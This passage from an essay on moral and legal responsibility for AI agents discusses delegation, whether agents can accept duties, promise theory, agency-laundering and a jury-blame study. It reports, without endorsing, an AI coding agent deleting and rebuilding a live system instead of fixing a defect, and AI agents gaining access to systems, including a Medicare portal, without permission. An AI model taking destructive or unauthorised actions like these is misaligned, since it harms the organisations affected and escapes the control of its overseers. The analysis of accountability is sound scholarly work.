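That is the best reply to Matthias, but a risk that is low in one conversation may not be low for a company that runs the same system millions of times. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm in each conversation. One user could reasonably treat such harm as a freak accident, but a company that expects ten million conversations should expect about ten such harms.

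Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, makes a similar point about the widespread use of such systems, assigning responsibility to the humans who delegate to them. In one example, a care home uses robots to help residents stand up. A resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders. Nobody foresaw the harm, but the designers had prepared the robot for this work, a regulator had approved it, and the home had handed the lifting over to it. Porter argues that the harm is attributable to all of them as if they had done it personally, because the robot acted in their place.

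Porter means by this that they have to answer for the decision to delegate. They also deserve blame if they were negligent, if their assessment of the risks ignored moral values, or if the robot's purpose did not justify the risk. Relieving the staff of exhausting work and making residents' lives easier might well justify it, but a small saving for the owners probably would not.

On Porter's argument, each group also has duties before anything goes wrong. Developers should explain the system's limits to users, and users should stay within them. Regulators should hear from the people who will bear the risk. Those who make the decisions should record their reasons under their own names. The robot itself need not have any duties. Porter admits that an injured child's mother may take little comfort from hearing that several groups are all responsible, so she allows some of them to bear more responsibility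 than others, depending on the case.

### What it would take to accept a duty

Porter also allows that future machines could bear a minimal share of moral responsibility if they learned to act out of genuine concern for others. That is a demanding standard for owing a duty. A lower standard is that the agent can accept a duty, as Luca did when he signed up for the late shift. His signature mattered because he understood the job, could have said no, would still be around on the night of the shift and had something to lose.

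**Understanding.** Luca's signature would prove little if he couldn't read the roster. An agent built on a language model can usually do more than recite its instructions. It can discuss unusual cases, such as a caller without papers, and often notice when two rules conflict. By that test, it may understand the shift as well as some doormen do. The Cambridge chapter is sceptical of such tests, noting that translation programs can translate a sentence perfectly without understanding it. This hardly matters for an assigned duty, since the manager mainly needs the agent to handle odd callers correctly. A moral duty seems to require more, such as some grasp of why leaving a person in the snow is bad.

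Under the ADOPT protocol an agent can turn down a role, and an agent built on a language model can decline a task. But an agent's consent is least convincing when the party that benefits from it also had the power to produce it. If the manager can retrain the agent whenever it refuses, its eventual agreement shows only that the training worked. Luca's upbringing shaped him too, but the manager didn't direct it to get the late shift filled.

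An agent that accepts a duty on Monday must still be the same agent when the duty falls due on Friday. This requirement is hard for a single running copy of an AI system to meet, since the copy may last only a few hours, but easier for a product with a stable name and records. An assigned duty can survive a great deal of change in whoever holds it. A company, for example, still owes its debts even if all its employees leave.

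**Something at stake.** The Cambridge chapter's argument about being affected applies here, but it works better as an argument about blame than about owing. Suppose Luca is dying and promises to return a neighbour's key. He won't be punished if he forgets, but he still owes her the key. So a program's inability to suffer doesn't settle whether it can owe anything, though it does remove one of the usual reasons for trusting a promise. Compulsory insurance could pay the victims of a broken promise, but it wouldn't give the program any more reason to keep the next one unless its designers had built it to avoid such losses.

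Designers can meet enough of these conditions to make an assigned duty useful. They can test how an agent handles hard cases, let it decline work and preserve its records from day to day. The case for a moral duty is much weaker, because nobody has shown that current agents understand why a duty matters or have anything to lose.

### Promises without a conscience

Promise theory avoids most of these requirements. It describes systems whose parts act independently, and engineers first used it for software that manages computers. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) applies it to recent incidents in which AI agents gained access to systems without permission. In this theory, a promise is any signal of an agent's intention or purpose. By this definition, even a door handle promises to open a door, because its shape and position show people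 what it is for.

The theory's basic rule is that no agent can promise anything on behalf of another. Luca's manager can't promise that he will open the door, only that she will put him on the roster and send someone else if he doesn't turn up. Similarly, a company that sells a door agent can't strictly promise that the agent will never reveal the code, but it can promise to test the agent and to pay for any burglary that results if the agent does reveal it.

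It also resembles ADOPT, in which only the agent that must keep a commitment can make it. Promise theory goes further by treating even an order as only an attempt to get cooperation, which the receiver may be unable or unwilling to give. Burgess compares this to throwing a ball, because the catcher decides whether to catch it.

From this Burgess draws the Downstream Principle, which makes whoever receives something responsible for accepting it. A language model may return terrible advice, but the software around it determines whether to act on that advice, so the software is responsible for the result. The user is responsible for choosing to use the system. Burgess gives "ultimate responsibility" to the AI agent in one passage and to its owner in another. Both could be right if engineers should look for the fault in the agent and the owner should pay for the harm.

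The principle gives strange results when the parties are not cooperating. Burgess says a tool is downstream of the requests it receives and so is responsible for allowing access. By that reasoning, the Medicare portal would share responsibility for letting OpenAI's agent in. A householder who leaves a window open may be careless, but it is still the burglar who did wrong. Burgess allows negligence to shift the balance of blame, and an account of wrongdoing needs an addition like this because the principle alone identifies only who could have refused.

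The bigger limitation is that a promise of this kind involves no understanding and nothing at stake. If the handle comes off in the visitor's hand, it has broken its promise but hasn't wronged him. Promise theory therefore suits assigned duties, where people need to know what each part of a system is supposed to do. Burgess imagines that society might come to treat AI agents first as artefacts, then as something like minors, and eventually as responsible individuals. He thinks responsibility can extend to agents where tracing it to a human becomes impractical. But difficulty in finding the right human isn't evidence that the agent was at fault, though it is a reason to decide in advance who will pay.

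### Whether a machine's duty lets its owner off

A company could avoid responsibility by claiming that its artificial agent has duties of its own. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares and followed its incorrect advice. When he sought compensation, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" and that the airline was not responsible for it. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and awarded him C$812, as Medsker and Virmani recount. Porter uses the term "agency-laundering" for hiding one's own responsibility behind a technology. Users can do this too, and *Rethinking personhood and agency* warns that they may excuse a harmful result by saying that "the system decided".

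Blame can also fall on a nearby human who had little control. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. By Medsker and Virmani's account, which relies partly on blogs and trade sources, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a defect in December 2025 but instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon attributed the outage to user error, because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani want incident reports to name a human decision, and this explanation does, but they object that Amazon stopped at the engineer. Amazon required two people to approve such changes but had not extended that rule to the agent.

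Adding a human approver is therefore not enough to ensure that responsibility falls on the right party. Medsker and Virmani say that the approver needs to know why the agent proposes an action and to have the time to consider it and the power to stop it. An approver who has only ten seconds and an "approve" button has a duty but almost no control over the action.

A jury might make matters worse. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to each act as a juror in two of four cases, which included a fake kidnapping and a loss of data. The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and can't be legally at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

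In between 27% and 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it, blame moved to the victim or the user, not only to the company. Arithmetic could account for some of this. If a juror had given the victim 10%, the user 20%, the company 50% and the AI 20%, scaling up the other shares to total 100% without the AI would raise the victim's to 12.5%, even though the juror's opinion of the victim had not changed.

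Even a small increase in a victim's share of responsibility can cost her a lot of money. Contributory negligence bars compensation to a victim who is at all at fault, so if she lost $100,000 and the jury finds her 1% responsible, she gets nothing. Under a rule that only deducts her share, she could still recover $99,000.

This is a good reason not to give the machine a share of the fault, but not a reason to deny it an assigned duty. Similarly, the law often makes an employer pay for harm that an employee causes at work, a doctrine called vicarious liability, which Porter compares with her own account of delegation. Luca's duty to open the door doesn't reduce what the owners owe an injured visitor. In the triangle model, too, shares of responsibility don't have to add up to 100%.

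The building could therefore give its door agent a duty to answer within a minute and still make the owners liable for the whole loss if it fails. An engineer could use the agent's duty to identify what to repair, and the visitor would know to sue the owners. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a legal rule that would support this arrangement, under which a victim could recover all the damages she is entitled to from any one of the companies or users that failed to take reasonable care with generative AI. In certain discrimination cases, a 2026 Colorado law instead apportions fault between developers and deployers.

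Even when a company is clearly liable, people may discount its part. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer to their story, participants saw the user as less of a cause, although separate scales let them rate everyone highly. An agent with official duties could have a similar effect on how people see its owner. Researchers could test this by describing the same accident twice, once with an agent that "must open the door" and once with a company whose system must open it, and comparing how much responsibility people assign to the company. Until this is tested, a contract that gives the agent a duty should state in the same sentence who pays.
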